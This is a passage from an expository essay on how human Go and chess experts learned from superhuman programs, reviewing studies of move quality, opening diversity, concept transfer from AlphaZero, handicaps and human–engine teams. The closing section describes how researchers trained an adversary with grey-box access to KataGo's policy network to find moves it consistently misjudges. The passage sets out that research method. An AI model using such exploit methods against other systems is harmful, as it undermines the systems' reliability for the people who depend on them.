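Handicap games against a fixed program would test professionals' improvement more directly. In a match that Lantz describes, Shin Jinseo, the top human player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, lost the first game and won the next two. But professionals had no superhuman program to play before AlphaGo, so there is no earlier score to compare with this result.

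The circularity makes the size of the improvement uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If it did, players would have adopted many moves that programs rate highly but that are no better for humans, while still winning more often when their moves scored well.

### AlphaGo's matches or the public programs

In 2016, professionals could learn from AlphaGo's games but couldn't use it to analyze their own. In 2017 they gained access to programs that could evaluate any position. If the matches caused the improvement, it should have begun soon after March 2016.

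Shin and colleagues' main comparison can't show whether professionals improved because of AlphaGo's victory or because of the release of superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017, since it treats the two as a single event. Choi and colleagues' weekly averages are more useful here. They show that move quality stayed roughly level for the 11 months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul and began to rise after Leela's update.

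The rise was also gradual. Move quality was improving by 0.007 points per quarter before the update, and 0.116 points per quarter faster afterwards. According to these estimates, professionals were about 0.15 points above their old trend in the first full quarter after the update and about 1.3 points above it by the end of 2019. A single shock to players' assumptions would more likely have produced a sudden jump. Continuing growth fits with more people taking up the tool, people continuing to use it, and stronger tools following it.

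Professionals have also described learning from Go programs. Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jinseo, who said in 2019 that he had used a program since 2017 and now learned by studying its win rates for individual moves. South Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero. The improvement was larger among younger players, whom the researchers expected to use the programs more.

The matches did have some influence. Baker and Fan wrote in *Innovations of AlphaGo* (April 2017) that players of all levels were already testing new moves inspired by AlphaGo. One was the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player takes territory by placing a stone three lines from each edge of a corner where the opponent already has a stone. Players had long avoided it in the opening because the standard continuation gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges,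 and DeepMind reported that at least one professional had already tried its version in an official game. Baker and Fan both worked with AlphaGo, so they had an interest in describing its influence, but readers can easily check whether a move was played in an official game.

The dates still leave some doubt about Leela's role. AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins came only weeks before the update, and they gave professionals far more material to study than the five games in Seoul had. Leela Zero, which Choi and colleagues say had a substantial impact on professionals, appeared a few months later. Nobody has data on which players used which programs and when, so researchers have to infer the cause from timing. The timing suggests that public programs were the main source of the measured improvement, and AlphaGo's games gave players a reason to trust them.

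### Changes that began before AlphaGo

Professional play was already changing in another respect. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly fights across the board depend on one another, a property they call strategic tension, in games from 1980 to 2026. They treat a position as a network that connects groups of stones and contested areas of empty points. To find the connections, they place an extra stone on a random empty point and see how KataGo's forecast of who will control each part of the board changes. The strength of the link between parts i and j is

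w(i,j) = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δᵢ·Δⱼ| · √(Eᵢ·Eⱼ) / 19

where

- d is the distance between the two parts, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, so that distant parts count for less;
- Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in KataGo's forecast for the two parts, and the average is over several random stones (usually five);
- Eᵢ and Eⱼ are weights. Between two groups, they are larger when the groups have few liberties. Between a group and a contested area, they are larger when the group has many liberties and the area is big;
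- 19 is the width of the board.

The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these link strengths. If a disturbance passed repeatedly along the links, it would eventually grow by this factor at each step. Tension is high when many parts of the board have strong links, so that one move can affect several fights at once. Cerioli and colleagues average the tension at each move across a set of games and add up the averages for the first 200 moves.

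They grouped the games into four-year periods, with about 150 games in each, and found that tension rose over time. A straight line accounts for 64% of the variation between the periods' averages (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002), but it can't show when the change happened. The averages were fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above their pre-2008 level.

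The researchers connect the start of the rise with Crazy Stone and other early programs that used tree search. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, so professionals are unlikely to have improved by learning from them. The internet is another possible explanation, because by 2008 professionals could study large databases and play opponents in other countries online. The evidence for the early part of the rise covers only two four-year periods, or about 300 games, so the starting date is approximate.

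A rise in tension from 2008 doesn't necessarily conflict with Shin and colleagues' flat trend, because tension measures style, and more of it doesn't mean better play. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, and beginners have the most because they keep starting fights they can't resolve. Tension also peaks in the middle of the game, mostly after the 60 moves that Shin and colleagues graded. Professionals could therefore have begun playing more entangled games around 2008 without choosing better opening moves.

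The earlier rise makes it harder to credit AI with the whole change in tension. Cerioli and colleagues argue that modern professionals learned their style from programs, and the peak in 2016–2019 fits this. But simple spatial habits seem to count against it. Programs in computer tournaments tend to play further from the previous move than professionals do, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Since 2016 professionals have moved slightly away from the programs on all three.

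However, those tournament programs ranged from amateur strength to superhuman. Leela Zero, which professionals actually studied, was close to human players in these habits, so professionals had little to copy. Its tension was only slightly above theirs in the modern era. The spatial comparison therefore rules out crude imitation but shows little about what players learned from Leela Zero.

Cerioli and colleagues cite Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) on changes in the opening. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening that follows. For each year, he calculated how much the mix of openings differed from the previous year's, using a statistic that is zero when the two mixes are identical.

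The figure jumped in 2018, a year after public programs arrived, and soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar pattern. No new families of openings appeared, and Beheim calls the disruption modest compared with the early twentieth century, when professionals abandoned openings that had dominated for centuries. Variety in the first two moves had reached its lowest point in 2012, so AI can't have caused that decline. However, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does associate AI with reduced diversity in professional play.

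Beheim found modest change and Shin's team found a surge of novelty in the same database because they looked at different points in the game. Professionals kept opening in the familiar corners but changed how they continued from there.

### Memorised moves and better judgement

Players could have raised their grades simply by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this explanation, three on decision quality and two on novelty.

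To test for memorisation, the researchers removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved after 2016. This rules out the simplest form of memorisation, but players could have memorised some of the remaining moves from Leela Zero or an older version of KataGo, which would not always agree with the version that graded them.

Next they split the games into blocks of ten moves. After move 20, almost every game has reached a position no professional has faced before, so nobody could have memorised the best reply to the whole board. Yet decision quality improved in these later moves too, up to move 50.

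The third test measured how well players replied when their opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. Someone who had only memorised that sequence would no longer know what to play. These replies also improved, but players can prepare for likely departures by studying with a program, which, as Choi and colleagues point out, displays the best responses to any move a user tries.

To test whether professionals were copying their novel moves from programs, the researchers first looked only at novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game after 2016. The researchers then had a program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the database, dated just before superhuman AI arrived. If professionals had been copying new sequences from programs, many of their novel moves should have stopped counting as novel. The trend hardly changed,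 but 600,000 moves amount to only about 10,000 openings, a small sample of what players could have seen while studying.

These tests make it very unlikely that players merely memorised whole-board sequences, but they are much weaker evidence against memorisation of local patterns. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, which they can use even when the rest of the board is new to them. Beheim gives the example of two games, played in 1916 and 2017, that diverge at the fourth move but contain the same five-move corner sequence, at moves 8 to 12 in one and moves 10 to 14 in the other. A professional who memorised AlphaGo's version of the 3-3 invasion could play it at move 25 of a game that matched nothing in the database, and this would improve the average for that stage.

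Knowing a joseki is useful, and choosing the right one requires some judgement about the surrounding stones, but a player can learn joseki without getting better at evaluating unfamiliar positions. Better evaluation should show most clearly in the middle of the game, where standard sequences have run out. Choi and colleagues found that the effect was strongest early in the game, which suggests that much of the learning was about openings.

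Modern professionals' mistakes have the same pattern. Cerioli and colleagues counted how often professionals since 2016 made moves that lost three or more points of territory while the game was still open. This almost never happened in the first 40 moves. The rate was about 5–10% between moves 80 and 150, and it approached 15% between moves 170 and 190. Fatigue and time pressure probably contribute to the later errors. Without the same count for older games, the figures don't show how much play has improved at either stage.

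Researchers can't use the archives to separate local patterns from judgement much further than this, because the archives record what players chose, not what they had studied. To go further, researchers would have to control what players study and then test them on positions they haven't seen before.

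## Teaching grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and collected chess positions that illustrated each one. They tested four grandmasters, all former or current world champions, then showed them AlphaZero's moves and tested them again on new positions. All four scored better the second time. The journal PNAS published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

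### Knowledge that only the program has

Schut and colleagues use M for the knowledge encoded in a program and H for what people know, and the two only partly overlap. McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for familiar ideas, such as king safety, from a list written by people, so they could find only ideas in the overlap. Schut and colleagues looked for M − H, the knowledge in the program that people don't have.

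A program might outplay people only because it calculates further, so its strength doesn't prove that M − H contains anything. The researchers excluded raw computing power and looked for new knowledge, or new ways of combining what people already know. Their best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37. If Go players now count that move as ordinary knowledge, as David Silver claims, the idea has moved from M − H into the overlap. The researchers tried to produce the same kind of transfer deliberately in chess.

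### From a preferred line of play to a concept vector

The method assumes that each idea corresponds to a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations. A concept vector v has one weight for each of the 16,384 activations in the layer the researchers studied most. As with a probe, the weighted sum of the activations z, written v · z, should be higher when the idea is present. But fitting a probe requires labelled positions, and nobody can label positions for an idea that people don't have.

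For a known idea, a researcher can gather positions that contain it and require v · z ≥ 0 in each. Schut and colleagues call an idea static if a single position can show it. They used static ideas only to check that their method could recover ideas chess players already have names for. The new ideas they wanted were dynamic, meaning they appear over a sequence of moves, as a plan does.

AlphaZero's tree search supplied the material. From any position, the search finds the continuation that AlphaZero rates best and many that it rates lower. The researchers took the best one and an inferior one, and looked for the vector with the smallest L1 norm,

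|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

where

- z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the preferred continuation;
- z⁻(t) is the same for the inferior continuation;
- T is the length of the continuations, and d is the number of activations in the layer.

A vector of zeros would satisfy this condition as written, so a working version must also require a minimum difference between the two sides. Suppose the minimum is 1 and the layer has only three activations. At some point they are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred continuation and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in the inferior one. The solution with the smallest L1 norm puts a weight of 2 on the first activation and zero on the others, since 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1. Using only the second activation would require a weight of −2.5, and the third can't contribute because it is the same in both. Minimising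 the L1 norm tends to produce vectors that are mostly zeros, which suits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with everything irrelevant removed.

The researchers added more constraints of the same form by also using inferior continuations that branched off later in the preferred line. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of continuations that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them could be arbitrary.

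The researchers also used only starting positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. If an idea distinguishes two versions this strong, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training.

Even so, a few continuations provide far fewer constraints than there are weights to choose, so the calculation can often find a vector that fits one position and is useless elsewhere. Finding real ideas therefore depends mostly on the two filters that follow.

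### Filtering for what is teachable and new

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the idea from examples. For each vector, the researchers searched for other positions where AlphaZero's preferred continuation met the same constraints. They call these positions prototypes. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero's network whose first choice matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

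In the examples that Schut and colleagues report, the students learned much more from the prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on unseen prototypes of the same concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions, so the prototypes were good general training too.

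The second filter tests whether the idea is new to people. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857. The board positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied (728 directions, against 730 for the grandmasters' games), so the difference arose inside the network.

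Each vector then received a novelty score:

novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

The error is the squared distance between the vector and the closest match that can be made by combining those k directions. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the idea better than human games do. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

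This test measures whether an idea is uncommon in grandmasters' games, not whether they know it. They may know an idea but rarely get a chance to play it. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because they thought verbal ones would be worse. Any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, since the words come from those ideas.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the vectors, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. That left about 1.75%, though the researchers don't say how many they started with. They tested 13 concepts on the grandmasters.

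### Qc1 and a queen sacrifice

In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's king, whose defences are weakened. AlphaZero plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's back row to start regrouping its pieces on the side of the board away from Black's king. Most players would instead continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on the king's side. AlphaZero's plan takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to prepare, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

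In a puzzle for another concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points for six by the conventional count. White comes out of this trade better if the pawn is on h6, but is lost if the pawn hasn't moved.

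A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn that was sheltering White's king. The researchers admit that what the two puzzles have in common may not be clear. They compared the concept vector with vectors for named ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrows the idea down without defining it. The grandmasters had only the examples to learn from, whereas Press and Golubev later had language models put a program's ideas into words.

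### The grandmasters' scores

The experiment had three phases:

1. The grandmasters solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, this time with the continuations that AlphaZero's search had found.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's answer.

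| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the player solved none of four puzzles before and two of four afterwards.

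The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called moves "clever" and "something new", and one called a plan AlphaZero had found "not natural". They also found the positions hard. One called a puzzle very complicated and said it wasn't easy to understand what to do. Schut and colleagues suspect that people decide too early which ideas matter in a position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

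### Other reasons the scores could have risen

The improvement is probably more than luck, but the evidence is thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error is too small to match their own counts. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still pass a conventional test of significance, but by much less. A cruder test uses only the ten concepts where the score changed. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of eight or more rises would be about one in 18. Both calculations treat the concepts as independent, although the results come from only four people, one of whom accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles.

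The researchers reply that very few people play at this level, and they present the study as a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up. They gave each player different concepts because they couldn't know in advance which ones people could learn. This let them test more concepts, but each with only one player.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes no control group for the grandmasters, although its experiments with networks compared a student that studied a concept's prototypes with one that studied random positions. Another group of grandmasters might have improved as much after spending the same time on other difficult positions from AlphaZero's games. Those players would still have learned from AlphaZero, but the extracted concepts would have added nothing.

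The players may also have learned what sort of answer to expect. The researchers had selected every puzzle to illustrate an unusual idea, so a player who noticed in the second phase that AlphaZero's answers were often quiet and strange could have done better in the third by distrusting the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for unobvious moves routinely and so are less likely to be affected by seeing AlphaZero's answers. That is reasonable, but the first player missed all 12 initial puzzles, so routine searching had evidently not been enough. Including similar positions where the natural move was right would have made it harder to improve just by distrusting natural moves.

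Counting agreement with AlphaZero as success is fairly reasonable, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster and the researchers had excluded continuations that it rated about equally. But a player got no credit for a different good move, and could get full credit for the right move without seeing the plan behind it. A player who starts a plan such as the one beginning with Qc1 may not be able to finish it, because it takes many accurate moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lessons. Playing out the test positions as well would show whether the players could use what they had learned.

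The study also didn't measure whether the grandmasters later played better in tournaments. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions in elite chess and found no marked effect from neural-network programs, unlike the jump in the quality of professional Go play after 2016.

### How much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn

Many of the 97.6% of vectors that failed the first filter probably fitted only one position and represented no idea. Schut and colleagues also attribute the failure rate to their rule for choosing a student that didn't already know the concept, so a vector could fail even if people would have found it easy to learn. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how much AlphaZero knows that people can't learn.

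The researchers selected the 13 tested concepts for being teachable. They could find only ideas that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and they kept those that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. This excluded ideas that are spread over the network in a more complicated way and ideas that take a million training games to absorb. The study therefore gives some evidence that people can learn part of what was previously found only in AlphaZero, but it doesn't show how large that part is. Lomasov and colleagues add that the study covered only standard chess positions.

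Using an earlier AlphaZero as the student makes this harder to judge. It has the same design as the finished version and some of the same training, so it might easily learn things that no person could. A grandmaster might also learn things that it couldn't, because a grandmaster, unlike a network trained to copy moves, can ask what a move is for.

Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, and colleagues want to extend it by having a language model teach through conversation. They concede that this would make controlled comparisons exceptionally difficult, because the student's replies would shape each lesson.

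No other team appears to have repeated the original experiment. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy. But they published all the puzzles, so others could repeat the teaching without access to AlphaZero. One group of strong players could study these puzzles while another studied equally hard positions chosen without the concept vectors. Both groups could then take a test in which the natural move is sometimes correct.

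## Who gained, what became uniform and how large the gap remains

Go professionals chose better opening moves on average after superhuman programs became public, but the change varied between players. The average doesn't show whether players now choose the same moves as each other, or how far the best players still are behind the programs.

### Age, access and rank

Nobody has records of who studied with a program, but Choi and colleagues expected younger players to use programs more. They therefore compared the improvement of players who were under 27 in February 2017 with that of older players, which cancels out any change that affected both groups equally.

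The two groups' opening moves had been about equally good until then. Afterwards, the younger players gained 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points per move more than the older ones, depending on which other differences the researchers adjusted for. Over the 15 moves graded in each game, that is three or four percentage points of winning chance. When the researchers split the players into three age groups, the youngest third gained 0.34 points more per move than the oldest, and the middle third gained 0.25 more than the oldest. Older players used programs too, so these comparisons probably understate how much using a program helps.

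Younger players also won 58.5% of their games against older ones in 2017–2019, up from 53.1% in 2015–2016. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the younger players were gaining experience while many of the older ones were past their best. After adjusting for rank and other factors, Choi and colleagues estimate the gain at 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves explain only about a fifth of it.

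Access to programs mattered as well. Chinese and South Korean professionals improved more than Japanese ones, who had less exposure to AlphaGo. Bilalić summarises an earlier study that offers a more direct comparison. South Korean players doing military service could not use the public programs and did not improve significantly, while those outside the army did. Military service probably also left them less time for other practice, so the lack of a program may not fully explain the difference.

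The gains differed much less by rank. Choi and colleagues found that move quality improved by up to 44.8% among the top tenth of players and by up to 49.3% among the bottom fifth. Even the best professionals could learn from the new programs, because the programs played better than any of them. A 2015 version of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals, had brought no measurable improvement.

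The effects in professional shogi were more mixed. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* reports that AI narrowed the differences in innate ability between players of the same age. But in 2018–2019 the players' results split into a stronger and a weaker cluster, and the study suggests that AI led some players to retire earlier. An AI tool can therefore reduce one kind of inequality among experts while the field becomes more divided overall.

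### Chess computers as training partners

Weaker players can learn from a program long before it is superhuman. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studies the chess computers that went on sale in Western Europe in 1977. The early models played like amateurs at best. Players in the Soviet Union had practically no access to them until 1989, so the researchers could compare the two regions before, during and after the years when only Western Europe had them. The data cover about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

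Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points on average. Against a previously equal opponent, that raises the expected score from 50% to 51.6%. The data show where players lived but not whether they used a chess computer, so the estimate includes players who never did. The effect on actual users was probably larger.

The timing supports the researchers' explanation. Western and Soviet players followed similar trends before 1977, Western players pulled ahead while only they had chess computers, and the difference disappeared after 1989. However, the end of the Cold War changed much else for Soviet players, including how easily they could travel and get foreign chess books, so the comparisons within each region are more convincing. In those comparisons, only players weaker than the best computer on sale that year clearly benefited, and general changes in society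 can't easily explain that pattern.

Gaessler and Piezunka think the computers helped by replacing human training partners, who were often hard to find. Players in countries with many chess events had less need of a substitute, and they gained less. A one-standard-deviation increase in events per player reduced the benefit by about a quarter. Players with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed tournaments for practice.

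But the computers were an imperfect substitute. Players with access to them were less likely than players without to turn an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that playing a machine that never tires gives people little practice at punishing human lapses. These players may also have been winning more games without a blunder, which would leave each blunder less room to change the result.

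AlphaZero's influence is harder to detect at the top of chess, where Bilalić found steady improvement from 1985 to 2021 but no jump after neural-network programs arrived. Yet the world champion Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". A player can adopt AlphaZero's ideas and choose different moves without playing better. Elite chess players had also been studying with programs stronger than themselves since the early 2000s, so they had less to catch up on than Go professionals did in 2017.

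### Fewer corner patterns, more new games

As Go professionals improved, their openings became more alike. *The dual edges of AI*, a second study by Choi and colleagues, examines joseki, the standard corner sequences. The researchers defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board and found 80,952 different patterns in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021.

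They measured how concentrated the choices were with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one pattern's share of all the patterns played that year. If players used n patterns equally often, each share would be 1/n and the index would also be 1/n. So dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration.

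| | Before Leela's 2017 update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| HHI | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
| Equivalent number of equally common patterns | about 200 | about 20 |
| Share of the pattern that became most common | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |

The old favourites quickly fell out of use, and four of the five patterns that replaced them had been rare before 2017. The best players converged the most. The ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals that year, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that a program shows which move is better without explaining why, so only a very strong player can make full use of its advice.

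This is compatible with their finding that lower-ranked players improved slightly more. That study measured the winning chance players lost in the opening, and weaker players had more to gain by removing bad moves. They could do that without adopting the latest patterns as fully as the leaders did.

Much of the convergence probably comes from copying. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports that professionals began to imitate the programs' preferred moves after AlphaGo, most clearly in the first 50 moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a comparison of 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, in which agreement rose steeply from 2017. Agreement alone could mean that players had independently learned to find better moves, but that is a much less likely explanation for hundreds of professionals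 playing the same eight-move sequence within a few years of a program recommending it.

Shin and colleagues, however, found that professional games became more novel over the same period. The two results are compatible because Shin's team compared the whole board with all earlier games, while Choi's team compared the patterns in single corners with others played in the same year.

Suppose players choose from 20 standard patterns in each of the four corners. That allows 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, before counting different move orders, so a game can easily be the first to contain a particular combination even if every corner in it is standard. With 200 patterns per corner, there would be 1.6 billion combinations. Going from 200 patterns to 20 would therefore cut the number of combinations by a factor of 10,000 but still leave more than enough for most games to be new.

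This explains why novelty could persist as players' moves converged. Novelty rose because the programs' moves differed from decades of human practice, so a game that used them left the known sequences early. As more players adopted these moves, they became common among current players while still being new by historical standards. If programs stopped suggesting new moves, novelty should fall again as the archive filled with games that used the current ones.

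AI doesn't always make players more alike. *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, an early summary of the research on chess computers, reports that players with access to these computers used more diverse moves and tried new strategies in important games. Players mainly practised against those computers, which offered a single reply. A modern Go program instead ranks candidate moves by winning chance, and everyone who consults it gets much the same ranking.

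Whether uniformity is harmful depends on why the new patterns are popular. Choi and colleagues found that the new patterns gave both sides more equal chances than the old ones, so players lost little by giving up the inferior sequences. Players also spent less time on the opening and more on the later stages, where preparation helps less. But separate versions of AlphaZero favoured different chess openings, which shows that some of a program's preferences are accidents of training. If nearly everyone studies with similar programs, equally good alternatives can disappear, and human games are less likely to reveal any error the programs share.

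### What a head start is worth

A handicap can measure the remaining gap better than even games can, because a superhuman program wins almost every even game. With a two-stone handicap, White moves first and usually gets no meaningful compensation in points.

The value of this head start can be worked out from level games, where White normally gets about 7 points for moving second. Without that compensation, the player who moves first is about 7 points ahead and the other is about 7 points behind. An extra move near the start turns that deficit into a lead, so it is worth about 14 points. Two stones give Black the first move without compensation plus one extra move, or about 21 points in total.

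The top human player, Shin Jinseo, won two of his three two-stone games against KataGo. Three games are too few to establish his true chances, since a player who would win only one such game in four would still win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. But the result suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best human is roughly two or three stones, which is surprisingly small given how rarely any human could expect to win a level game.

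The gap is small on each move but adds up over a game. If each side makes 100 moves, KataGo has to gain only about a fifth of a point per move to overcome a 21-point head start. A player who loses so little per move is still extremely good, but in an even game those losses add up to far more than KataGo needs to win.

Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points. In the part of each game where both sides still had at least a 10% chance of winning, programs in computer tournaments made errors on 2.1% of moves, compared with 4.4% for modern professionals. Over whole games, the rates were 21.0% for the programs and 5.0% for the professionals, but these figures are misleading. A program that is well ahead will often give up points to make its win safer, and a program that is hopelessly behind often plays on when a professional would resign.

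The best of those programs probably make fewer errors than the average suggests, because some of the others played only at amateur strength. However, KataGo's grading may undercount the errors of all the programs.

In chess, grandmasters have taken larger head starts. In 2020 David Smerdon, playing with an extra knight, beat the program Komodo 5–1 in a match. An extra knight is a huge advantage between strong players, but an ordinary program isn't designed to play from so far behind. It chooses moves that hold up against replies as good as its own, so it may pass over a risky move that a human would find hard to answer. Leela's developers have since trained versions to play without a piece, and these are a tougher test of how much extra material a grandmaster needs.

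Resources can therefore make up for a large difference in skill, at least when the weaker player is already very good. A player with a head start can simplify the position instead of trying to outplay the program, which leaves the program fewer chances to catch up. The same head start would do nothing for a beginner. When Cerioli and colleagues had KataGo play against itself with 1,000 visits per move on one side and 2 on the other, the side that searched more won by 58 points on average. Part of that margin comes from desperate moves by the losing side, but it shows how quickly 21 points could disappear against a player who makes larger mistakes.

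Handicaps measure the gap only in ordinary play. A human who knew about a particular weakness has beaten KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

### Teams of humans and engines

A person could also try to improve on a program by working with it. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov's superiority counted for much less when both players could check their calculations with a computer.

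Chess players came to call teams of humans and computers centaurs, and tournaments that allowed any mix of the two were known as freestyle chess. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a well-known online freestyle event in 2005 using three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Their skill was in running the programs, comparing their suggestions and deciding which positions to analyze further.

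*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tests whether ordinary chess skill helps in this kind of play by comparing the same players' results in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. It concludes that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete, which fits the amateurs' success in 2005.

A human partner improves a program's play only by overruling it correctly more often than wrongly. Suppose that

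- the program makes a mistake on a share e of its moves;
- the human notices and corrects a share c of those mistakes;
- the human wrongly overrules a share f of the program's good moves.

If all mistakes are equally serious, the human helps only when e · c is greater than (1 − e) · f, where e is the program's error rate, c is the share of its errors the human corrects, and f is the share of its good moves the human wrongly overrules. With e at 2% and c at 50%, f has to stay below about 1%. If the program improves until e is only 0.2%, f has to stay below about 0.1%. The partnership can therefore stop being useful even if the human's judgment is as good as ever, because the program leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

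In 2017, people could still correct some mistakes made by chess engines. Even after hours of analysis, Matthew Sadler's programs kept choosing a losing queen retreat from AlphaZero's match with Stockfish, and a human partner who distrusted the move could have saved the game. Engines have become much stronger since then. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, almost every game now ends in a draw. Human judgement rarely adds enough to beat another well-equipped player, although this doesn't prove that it adds nothing, because a perfectly played game may well be a draw.

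Go professionals also rely heavily on the programs' evaluations. In an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jinseo said that players used to replay their games together and argue about which moves were mistakes, but that these discussions became almost meaningless once programs could score every move. A person could still improve on a program in positions it consistently gets wrong, but would need to know which positions those are.

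## How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues found positions that KataGo consistently gets wrong by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. KataGo did not change during this training. The adversary never became good at Go, but one of the researchers learned from it how to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

### Training against a fixed opponent

The researchers' attack could use KataGo's move probabilities and its estimate of who would win from any position, but not its network's weights. They call this grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it.

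The adversary trained much like AlphaGo Zero, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn to move. If it had also learned from KataGo's moves, it would have started to imitate KataGo.

The search also differed in that it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network instead of the adversary's own. Whenever a line of play reached KataGo's turn, the search picked a reply at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network.

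Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trap gives the adversary a 90% chance of winning if KataGo ignores it and 5% if KataGo answers correctly. An ordinary search assumes a competent reply, so it rates the trap at around 5% and rejects it. The adversary's search instead uses KataGo's own policy network to predict the reply. If that network gives the correct answer a probability of only 2%, the search rates the trap at 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 88%. The adversary can this way learn moves that would usually lose to a competent opponent.

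This method treats KataGo as if it never looked ahead. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes, so the researchers mostly used the less exact version.

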